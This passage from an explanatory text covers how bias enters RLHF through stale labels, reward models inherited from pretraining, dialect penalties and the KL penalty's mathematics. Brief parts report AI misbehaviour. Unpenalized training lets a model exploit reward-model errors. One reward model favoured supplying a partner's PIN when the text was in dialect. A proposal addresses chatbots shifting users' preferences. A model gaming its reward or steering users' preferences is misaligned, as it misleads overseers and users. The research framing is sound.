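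A developer could address part of this problem by aiming for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with better information and more time to think. A rater who enjoys the joke about lazy Italians only because of a false belief about how much Italians work might stop enjoying it after learning the facts.

This does not help when people's values change, since someone who loses or finds a religious faith need not know more than before. Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions. If employers have only ever offered a woman low-paid work, she may come to say that she prefers it, and a chatbot that accepted that answer would help to keep her in low-paid work.

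Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align models with the standards that suit a role, such as those of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do this in part, since labelers usually judge whether an answer is harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally enjoy it. On this view, a preference pair is fallible evidence about a standard. If most labelers fail to notice antisemitic tropes, their agreement does not make the tropes harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

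But standards change too. A newspaper clerk who sorted job ads by sex in the 1960s met the standards of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, which gives people a way to argue that an old label was a mistake, though somebody still has to decide when to reopen the negotiation.

If a model helps to shape what people want, the fact that it satisfies them proves little. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from this problem. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes at every step of an interaction, together with the person's beliefs and the state of the world. An AI system may try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

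- It must not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments.
- The person, looking back at the end, should still endorse what happened.
- It may shift the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It must not increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

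To limit shifts in preferences, a developer would estimate how a user's preferences would develop both with the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The developer would measure the distance between the two sets of preferences at each step, then cap both the largest single distance and the total across all steps.

Under this rule, with no intervention as the baseline, a chatbot that talked users out of a prejudice would use up its allowance as fast as one that talked them into it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences encode discrimination. Asking people to look back has a related weakness, because the system has already influenced the people who are judging it. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a prejudice may be content with it. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the thresholds open, and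 they report no experiments, so a developer could not yet apply the proposal.

### New definitions from developers and governments

A developer can make old labels obsolete by changing the instructions, even if raters' opinions stay the same. OpenAI publishes its instructions for model behavior in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework.

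In February 2025, OpenAI released a revision of its Model Spec that "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes the change as a move from avoiding controversial topics to discussing them objectively. If so, a labeler comparing a refusal with a frank answer about immigration and crime might have preferred the refusal under the older guidance and the frank answer under the newer guidance.

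On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favor. Its description of that ideology included discrimination by race or sex, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order applied only to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to meet the terms for both.

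OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also added defaults for following relevant social norms. Norms change over the decades and differ between countries, so the meaning of such a default changes with them, even if OpenAI keeps the same wording.

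Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, though the new headings suggest a bigger change. According to one passage he quotes, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". That conflicts with having a model act on its own moral forecasts, a skill close to the one PG-Predict rewards.

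Much of the argument over such documents comes from disagreement about what bias is. On one view, a model is biased if its output reinforces the disadvantage of a group that already has less power or status. A model that makes every engineer in its stories a man would be biased in this sense, even though most engineers are men, and the developer should correct it. On a rival view, a model is biased if it is inaccurate or applies different rules to different individuals, so deliberately changing the mix of characters is itself a bias.

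People who favor correcting skewed output argue that the web text used to train the model is already skewed, so leaving the output alone is not neutral. Opponents argue that correcting a skew requires choosing the right mix, and that this choice will reflect the developer's politics. Both sides would condemn a model that marks down a job applicant for having an Italian name, but they disagree about whether to correct the mix of characters in a story about engineers. A labeler's choice between two such stories would depend on which view the instructions took. A standard preference pair does not include those instructions, so a developer who reuses old pairs may train on a definition of bias that the company has since dropped.

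### Collecting fresh labels

The simplest remedy is to collect new labels regularly. In the calculation about the joke, the decline stopped when new labels were collected regularly, but only slowed a little otherwise.

The new labels have to outweigh or replace the old ones, though. Suppose annotators chose the answer with the joke in 70% of 100,000 old comparisons. Opinion has since reversed, and annotators chose it in only 30% of 20,000 new comparisons. In the pooled data, annotators chose it in 76,000 of 120,000 comparisons, or 63%, so the reward model still scores it higher.

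A developer could throw out old labels or give recent ones more weight. Keswani and colleagues point out that this suits real changes of mind, while methods that resist noisy labels suit random switching. If a rater is just tired, giving recent answers more weight will amplify the tired choices. If a rater's moral views are really changing, a method that resists noise may suppress the start of that change, because it first appears as a minority of labels that disagree with the rest.

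New labels alone do not show why raters' preferences have changed. Suppose the share of raters who prefer an answer with a compliment about Italian mothers rises from 50% to 65% in two years. Raters may have decided on reflection that the compliment is harmless. Their tastes may have drifted for no particular reason. Or chatbots may have repeated the compliment so often that it now sounds normal, in which case the developer is measuring the effect of its own product. The labels are the same in all three cases, and the next reward model trained on them will score the compliment higher.

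Better data collection could separate some of these causes. Repeating questions within a session would show how often raters change their answers through carelessness alone, and repeating them months later would show how much more often they change them over time. To isolate the influence of chatbots, researchers could randomly assign some people to go without them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment of this kind from before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook reduced political polarization.

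Moral learning is hard to distinguish from drift. Raters would have to explain why they changed their minds, and the developer would have to decide whether their reasons were good. That decision is itself a moral judgment, and developers collect labels to avoid making such judgments on their own.

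## How the reward model inherits bias from pretraining

In RLHF, preference judgments reach the language model only through the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, so it starts with what that language model has already learned. A language model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next word. To make a reward model, a developer takes a model that already follows instructions, replaces the last layer with one that turns the list into a single score, and trains the result on preference pairs.

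Developers build the reward model from a pretrained model because scoring an answer requires understanding it, and no collection of preference pairs is large enough to teach a model a language. But if the pretrained model associates "Italian" with "lazy", the reward model starts with that association too. Pretraining can therefore affect the finished model through the reward model as well as through the KL penalty. Lowering β weakens the penalty, but it also gives the reward model's scores more influence, so it cannot remove a bias that those scores contain.

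### "Love" and "freedom"

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a direct way to see what a reward model favors. They had the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. This exhaustive token search ranks every token, so the result does not depend on which answers a model happens to produce.

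One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "freedom" highest.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a coincidence by comparing ten high-ranking reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring whole vocabularies on all 54 would have taken too much computation, so they used words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled.

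One dictionary supplied 263 words for agency, which covers a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), or communion, which covers relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when it asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question.

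The effects were moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. If both sets of results followed bell curves, a random result from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set about 61% of the time.

The top of the ranking matters most because training pushes a model toward the highest-scoring answers. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favor words about love and friendship, but less strongly.

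The other dictionary supplied 2,040 words for five moral concerns. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed clearly on the negative questions. A model that ranks authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing may not be biased toward authority, so the evidence is stronger for agency, communion and care than for the other four moral concerns.

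### The same difference in the pretrained models

The ten reward models came from several developers, whose different data and methods could also have caused the pattern. Christian and colleagues therefore tested two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They measured the probability each model gave to 82 nouns, all single tokens in both vocabularies, as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and this again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-trained and the purely pretrained versions, so it was there before anyone collected preference data for these reward models.

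They also compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary. In theory, RLHF multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Running the formula backward gives the reward that would turn any one model into any other:

reward = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model) + a constant

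Used directly, this formula gives extreme values to junk. If one model gives a scrap of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers solved this by weighting the difference in log probabilities by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. The average of the two probabilities is 0.275 and the natural log of their ratio is about 2.3, so the score is 0.275 × 2.3, or about 0.63. The scrap of code scores almost zero. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The method ranked those ten words highest for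 the change from the original to the copy.

For the change from the small Gemma to the small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. The researchers repeated this for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of small models, though the study did not identify which pretraining text or developer choice produced it.

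### How much preference data it takes

These leanings would matter little if preference data could easily overwrite them. To test whether it could, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the small Llama and the small Gemma, with identical data and settings. They used all of one dataset, about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another. In the run with 77,000 pairs, they saved a copy every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary with each copy.

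The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". But the rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, and a gap still remained at the end.

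Across the runs, training on more pairs left a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma, while the dataset the pairs came from made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. Developers can reach that number, since Anthropic's published comparisons alone exceed it. The threshold is uncertain, though, because only the models trained on 106,000 pairs were above it.

It also does not hold for every base model. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the run with 77,000 pairs, and it remained after training on 106,000.

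Two other reward models, made by a different team, still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team had kept the original last layer alongside the new one and added a regularizer, a penalty meant to preserve the model's ability to write text. This may also have preserved the inherited leanings. Nobody has trained the same two models without the regularizer, so the 630,000 figure is weak evidence of how much data an ordinary reward model would need to close the gap.

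The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of what the model inherited. The runs also covered only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Nearly all of the tests used one-word answers, but people use chatbots for whole paragraphs. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. Even so, a reward model's preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on something like advice about a tax return.

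### From broad values to prejudice

Favoring love over freedom is not a prejudice against any group, but communion and agency are closely related to stereotypes. Christian and colleagues cite earlier research in which recommendation letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men. Psychologists also analyze stereotypes using the related dimensions of warmth and competence. For example, "Italians are charming but lazy" describes a group as warm but not competent. Because Christian and colleagues scored words without attaching them to groups, their results show that reward models can inherit a leaning from pretraining, but not that they inherit stereotypes about groups.

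One study of race and gender suggests the opposite. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on pairs of Reddit comments, treating the comment with more upvotes as preferred. They put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical answers. A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice chose the woman's version over the man's about 90% of the time.

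Before training on preference data, the base models had different leanings. When asked which of two answers was better, one favored "I am white." over "I am hispanic." and another did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, they converged, generally favoring "woman" and "black". Reward models trained on Anthropic's data tended to favor "white" over "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mostly from the preference data. The evidence is good, though asking a base model to choose between two answers is not quite the same test as reading a reward model's score.

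The two results are compatible. The Reddit data apparently contained a strong pattern that happened to involve these statements, and training on a strong pattern can override the base model's leanings. Ordinary preference data probably contain little relevant to love versus freedom, so the original leaning lasts longer. If that is right, the prejudices most likely to survive from pretraining are the ones that preference pairs rarely address, and covert bias is among them.

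Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models for stereotypes. They gave the models opening sentences from StereoSet, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", and compared the scores for a stereotyped continuation ("He came here illegally") and an opposite one ("He is a legal citizen"). Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favored stereotypes about gender and 12 favored stereotypes about occupations. None significantly favored the opposite in either category. On race, seven favored the stereotypes and seven favored the opposite.

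One popular Llama-based model chose the stereotype in about 64% of the gender pairs but only 43% of the race pairs, yet its overall score looked nearly neutral despite this difference. Across a wider set of 24 models, those that ranked higher on RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this relation disappeared among models from the same base family. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that base family predicted avoidance of stereotypes better than ranking did. Inheritance from pretraining would explain that, but so would differences in preference data, since developers who use newer base models also tend to use newer data.

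Preference data meant to prevent harm can also create bias. In the 2025 token search, "blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, along with "murderers" and "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear unusually often in the answers that raters reject as unsafe. A reward model could then learn to mark down a group's name as well as the insult.

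### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. Ten rules changed the grammar and ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect had judged each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had checked the pronunciation rules and rated the results high for preserving meaning but only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

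A reward model is accurate when it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The largest drop was 7 points, from 82% to 75%.

Some of the errors involved safety. When a prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal highest. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were also rewritten in dialect, the model scored an answer supplying a PIN above the refusal. Another model favored a sympathetic reply to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down, but favored a flat refusal when the replies were in dialect.

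Mire and colleagues also tested which dialect the reward models scored higher, regardless of the quality of the answer. On the rewritten text, all 17 favored standard English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their standard English versions, six models favored standard English, nine favored African American English and two showed no significant preference.

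The difference between the two tests makes the strong result harder to interpret. Software that applies 20 rules can produce sentences that nobody would write, and a reward model might give them low scores for awkwardness rather than dialect. The human-written texts avoid this problem, but they had no prompts and looked little like the answers that reward models usually score. A second analysis of these texts estimated how closely each one resembled African American English, and nine of the 17 models tended to give lower scores to texts that resembled it more. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

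When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored an answer in standard English above one in African American English. Training on these scores would steer conversations toward standard English. Not every user would object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role.

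The study does not show whether the errors came from pretraining, because it did not compare the reward models with their base models. It offers the scarcity of African American English in preference datasets as a partial explanation. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) examined several stages of training and found differences at each. In pretrained models, two versions of the same problem in different dialects called for less similar adjustments to the weights than two unrelated documents in standard English did. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words specific to African American English, but when they scored whole passages of reasoning, the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the model. A bias carried over unchanged from pretraining should vary less, so preference training probably alters the dialect bias as well as passing it on.

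### What training on biased scores does

A bias in the reward model's scores does not always carry over to the finished model. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to every answer when the user is white. The reinforcement learning method GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the half point cancels out. A bias causes problems only if it changes which answer ranks highest.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, separated these two effects in a recent Qwen-based reward model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, where the difference should not affect the answer. Then they used the model to score the same answer under both prompts. The score was higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%.

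Most of this was a constant bonus, which has no effect on GRPO training. But scoring an answer under the white prompt added 0.33 points if the answer was originally written for that prompt, and only 0.15 if it was written for the black prompt. The reward model was therefore also giving higher scores to answers that suited the race in the prompt, which does affect GRPO training.

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on examples that mentioned no people. The resulting model treated the groups in each pair much alike, but it was not very helpful. Reinforcement learning against the reward model made it more helpful but widened the differences in its yes-or-no decisions about people of different races and genders. It also added stereotypes and uninvited remarks about race or gender to the model's written answers.

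## The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model

The reward model's scores only partly determine what the finished model writes, because the KL penalty also pulls it back toward the reference model, including any lean the reference model has toward a stereotype. The strength of that pull depends on the penalty's weight (β), how clearly raters rejected the stereotype, and which model the developer uses as the reference.

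### The objective and its solution

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

Both terms are averages over the new model's answers to a prompt, and the divergence averages log(new probability / reference probability).

The exact solution is the formula that Christian and colleagues ran backward to compare two language models. The proof in Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, starts by dividing the quantity by β and collecting everything under one logarithm:

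average of log(reference probability × e^(reward/β) / new probability)

The top of this fraction is not a probability, because its values for all possible answers need not add up to 1. Calling their sum Z and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

target probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

The quantity to maximize is then log Z minus the KL divergence of the new model from this target. Z does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best possible model is the target itself.

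Suppose the reference model responds to the prompt about Italians at work with the stereotyped answer 90% of the time and the neutral answer 10% of the time, counting all wordings of each, and raters prefer the neutral answer 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the neutral answer's reward is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Since e^1.39 is 4, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, and the model gives it 31% of the time. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 4², or 16, and the model gives the neutral answer 64% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 4¹⁰, which is more than a million, and the model gives the neutral answer almost 100% of the time.

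The table shows the trade-off at five possible endpoints, with the stereotyped answer's reward set to zero.

| Share of neutral answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 0.5 | Total with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 31% | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 64% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.36 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
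| 100% | 1.39 | 2.30 | −0.92 | 0.24 | 1.16 |

With β = 1, going from 31% to 64% would add 0.46 to the average reward but 0.69 to the penalty. The model with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty is therefore the one at 31%, even though most raters dislike most of its answers.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a belief on new evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, then rescaling. The reference model is the prior, e^(reward/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the result. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, RLHF with β = 1 aims to produce the texts the reference model would write,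 given that they are inoffensive.

In the example, the neutral answer gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the stereotyped one gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the neutral answer's share of the 0.26 total is 31%. Similarly, someone who tests positive for a rare disease on a fairly good test can still be more likely not to have it.

Setting β below 1 amounts to counting the same evidence more than once. With β = 0.5, the raters' 80% counts twice, and with β = 0.1 it counts ten times, although nobody collected any more judgments. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty well, but it gives no reason to count each judgment ten to a hundred times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing β.

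Without a penalty, the model that earns the highest average reward always gives the single highest-scoring answer. If 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the model gives the first every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because giving any other answer lowers the average reward. They cite cases from translation, summarization and dialogue in which models trained this way wrote less fluent and less varied text.

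An unpenalized model can also exploit a reward model's errors. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to faults in this kind of training, the reward usually rises steadily and the run looks successful, but the divergence keeps growing and performance on held-out tasks falls, typically between steps 100 and 300.

Collapse is not always harmful, since a developer who wants to remove a stereotype would welcome getting the neutral answer every time. But if the reward model slightly prefers the stereotyped answer, the language model would give that answer every time instead.

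### "Algorithmic bias" and "preference collapse"

Xiao and colleagues instead want a model's answers to match people's preferences in proportion, so if 80% of raters prefer the neutral answer, the model should give it 80% of the time. They use the term algorithmic bias for a mismatch caused by the training method itself, which remains even when the reward model is perfect. This bias need not involve prejudice against any group. In the example with β = 1, the mismatch is between 31% and 80%.

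A developer could try to close the gap by adjusting β. A β of about 0.39 multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by 36, which takes them from 1:9 to 4:1 and matches the raters' 80%. But suppose the reference model is evenly split on another prompt where raters also prefer the neutral answer 80% of the time. The same β then produces odds of 36:1, or 97%, and matching the raters would take a β of 1. Since the developer normally sets one β for the whole run and the reference model's odds vary from prompt to prompt, no single value matches the raters on all prompts.

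Preference collapse is the extreme case, in which the trained model almost completely ignores a minority preference. Xiao and colleagues trace it to a lopsided reference model. If the reference probability of an answer is exactly zero, it stays at zero when multiplied by any finite number, however much raters like the answer. They also count a split of 99% to 1% as an extreme case, but the formula does not support this. If the reference model gave the neutral answer 1% of the time, training would raise that to about 4% with β = 1 and to 99.99% with β = 0.1.

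Xiao and colleagues also looked for lopsidedness in two real models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. Under the reference model, one answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But they suspect that length explains much of this. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can be much less probable than a short one with the same meaning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how lopsided the language models' preferences are.

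A small β can also produce collapse. Slocum and colleagues proved that when two answers compete, each one's trained probability is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it, with that share raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 to 100 at the usual settings. If the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the trained model gives an answer preferred by 70% of raters more than 99% of the time. When the researchers had a DPO-trained model write two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship.

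This sharpening removes a stereotype that most raters reject, but it also strengthens one that they slightly prefer. Suppose 55% of raters like a story a little better when the doctor is a man, and the reference model makes the doctor a man in half of its stories. With β = 0.1, the doctor would be a man in 88% of the trained model's stories.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting the loss. The formula supports the second explanation, since a larger β makes the result less sharp. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model.

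### Preference matching

To remove the mismatch, Xiao and colleagues worked out which penalty would make the trained model reproduce the raters' proportions. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, the only one that works is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the answer. Subtracting it from the reward encourages varied answers. The solution no longer depends on the reference model, and each answer's probability becomes proportional to e^reward. In the example, the neutral answer gets exactly 80%, whatever the reference model's split.

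The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. The match also depends on how accurately the reward model describes people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues want proportional answers only for questions with no single correct answer. On an arithmetic question, the model should give the correct answer even if many people get it wrong.

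The plain version of the method failed in practice. OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and lower figures usually mean more natural text. One sample from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. Xiao and colleagues suggest that nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and that a reward model trained on real answers does not reliably score them low enough.

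They therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Answers with a high enough probability under that model get the new penalty, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. This fixed the fluency problem, but it also means the method may not help a neutral answer that the reference model hardly ever gives.

The evaluation compared each model's relative preference between two sampled answers with the reward model's. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, improvements of 29% and 41%. These headline figures come from different settings, β = 1 for Llama and β = 0.1 for OPT. With the settings swapped, the improvements were about 13% for Llama and 24% for OPT.

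The method consistently reduced the mismatch, but by widely varying amounts. In the Llama run with the 29% improvement, the answers were also more than twice as long as those from standard RLHF and, by the paper's own measure, less varied. The experiments compared models with a reward model, not with people, and did not test for stereotypes.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weight variety and closeness separately. With a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on closeness, the neutral answer reaches 76% when the reference model starts at 10%, and 80% when it starts at 50%. Both results are close to the raters' figure, and no single β can achieve that in both cases. In their experiments, however, a weight on variety below 1 worked best. They suggest that raters disagree partly by mistake, and that some exaggeration of the majority view cancels out those mistakes.

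Matching raters' preferences is a questionable goal when it comes to prejudice. If a fifth of raters prefer to hear that Italians are lazy, a model that matches them perfectly will generate that claim a fifth of the time. A developer who finds this unacceptable has to treat whether Italians are lazy as a question with a right answer, and the method was not designed for such questions.

### How far the penalty preserves bias

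The penalty can preserve bias by keeping the new model close to a biased reference model, but at the usual settings it cannot, on its own, preserve a stereotype that raters clearly reject. With β = 1, the stereotyped answer in the example still appears 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would remain the more common answer after full training only if the reference model favored it by more than a million to one.

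The penalty prevents training from removing a bias completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best model under the penalty does too. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the stereotyped answer would still appear about once in 117,000 responses, which is rare for one user but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

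The same proof means that a neutral answer can always gain probability in theory, since language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a run with tens of thousands of prompts, so reinforcement learning cannot reinforce it directly. Supervised fine-tuning can help because people can write such answers themselves.

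The argument is much stronger for biases that do not affect the reward. If two answers have the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same for any value of β. Suppose users ask a chatbot for career ideas, and the reward model scores teaching and construction equally. If the reference model suggests construction to 70% of users who write in African American English and 40% of those who write in standard English, the optimal model under the penalty will do so at the same rates.

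*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for cases where the rewards differ. Suppose the reward model prefers teaching by the same amount for both dialects, and training multiplies the odds of suggesting it by 4. The probability that the model suggests teaching rises from 30% to 63% for speakers of African American English and from 60% to 86% for speakers of standard English. The odds are still 3.5 times higher for the second group. A very small β would push both probabilities toward 100% and nearly close the gap between them, but the ratio of the odds would not change.

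To test whether real training behaves this way, Li and colleagues trained small models on artificial sequences of symbols, then gave them the same reward for choosing any symbol from the correct group. The reference model gave some symbols in a group higher probabilities than others, depending on the preceding symbols. When β was 0.04 or higher, the trained models kept these relative probabilities almost unchanged.

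Removing the penalty did not make the models neutral. The small models settled on one symbol in each group, regardless of what had come before. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, instead amplified their original preferences, multiplying the logarithm of the odds by ten to twenty. A tenfold increase would turn odds of 9 to 1 into about 3.5 billion to 1. The researchers do not know why the two kinds of model differed, and they did not measure the effect on ordinary language tasks. Still, the Qwen3 result suggests that dropping the penalty could make an unnoticed bias much worse.

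The penalty's effect also depends on how a developer computes it. InstructGPT's method subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it separately to the quantity that training minimizes. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's version only approximates the intended penalty. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), GRPO's version in effect minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, token by token, and that divergence grows large when the new model stops writing something the reference model often writes.

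If the choice between the stereotyped and neutral answers depended on a single token, GRPO's version of the penalty with β = 0.1 would leave the stereotyped answer with a probability of about 6%, compared with about 0.001% under the standard penalty. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so real figures would differ, but its penalty preserves common stereotypes more than the standard one does.

### Which model serves as the reference

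*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Earlier training can therefore change the result a good deal. If fine-tuning has already moved the model from 10% neutral answers to 50%, preference training with β = 1 ends at 80% instead of 31%. The penalty then also preserves any new lean the model learned from the example answers.

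Some developers also replace the reference during the run. ProRL, a method for long training runs, periodically resets the reference to the current model. In the example with β = 1, if each round ran to its optimum, the neutral answer would reach 31% in the first round, 64% after one reset and 88% after two. So two rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one with β = 0.5. *What Broke & Why* cautions that resetting weakens the tie to the original model's abilities, and recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier.

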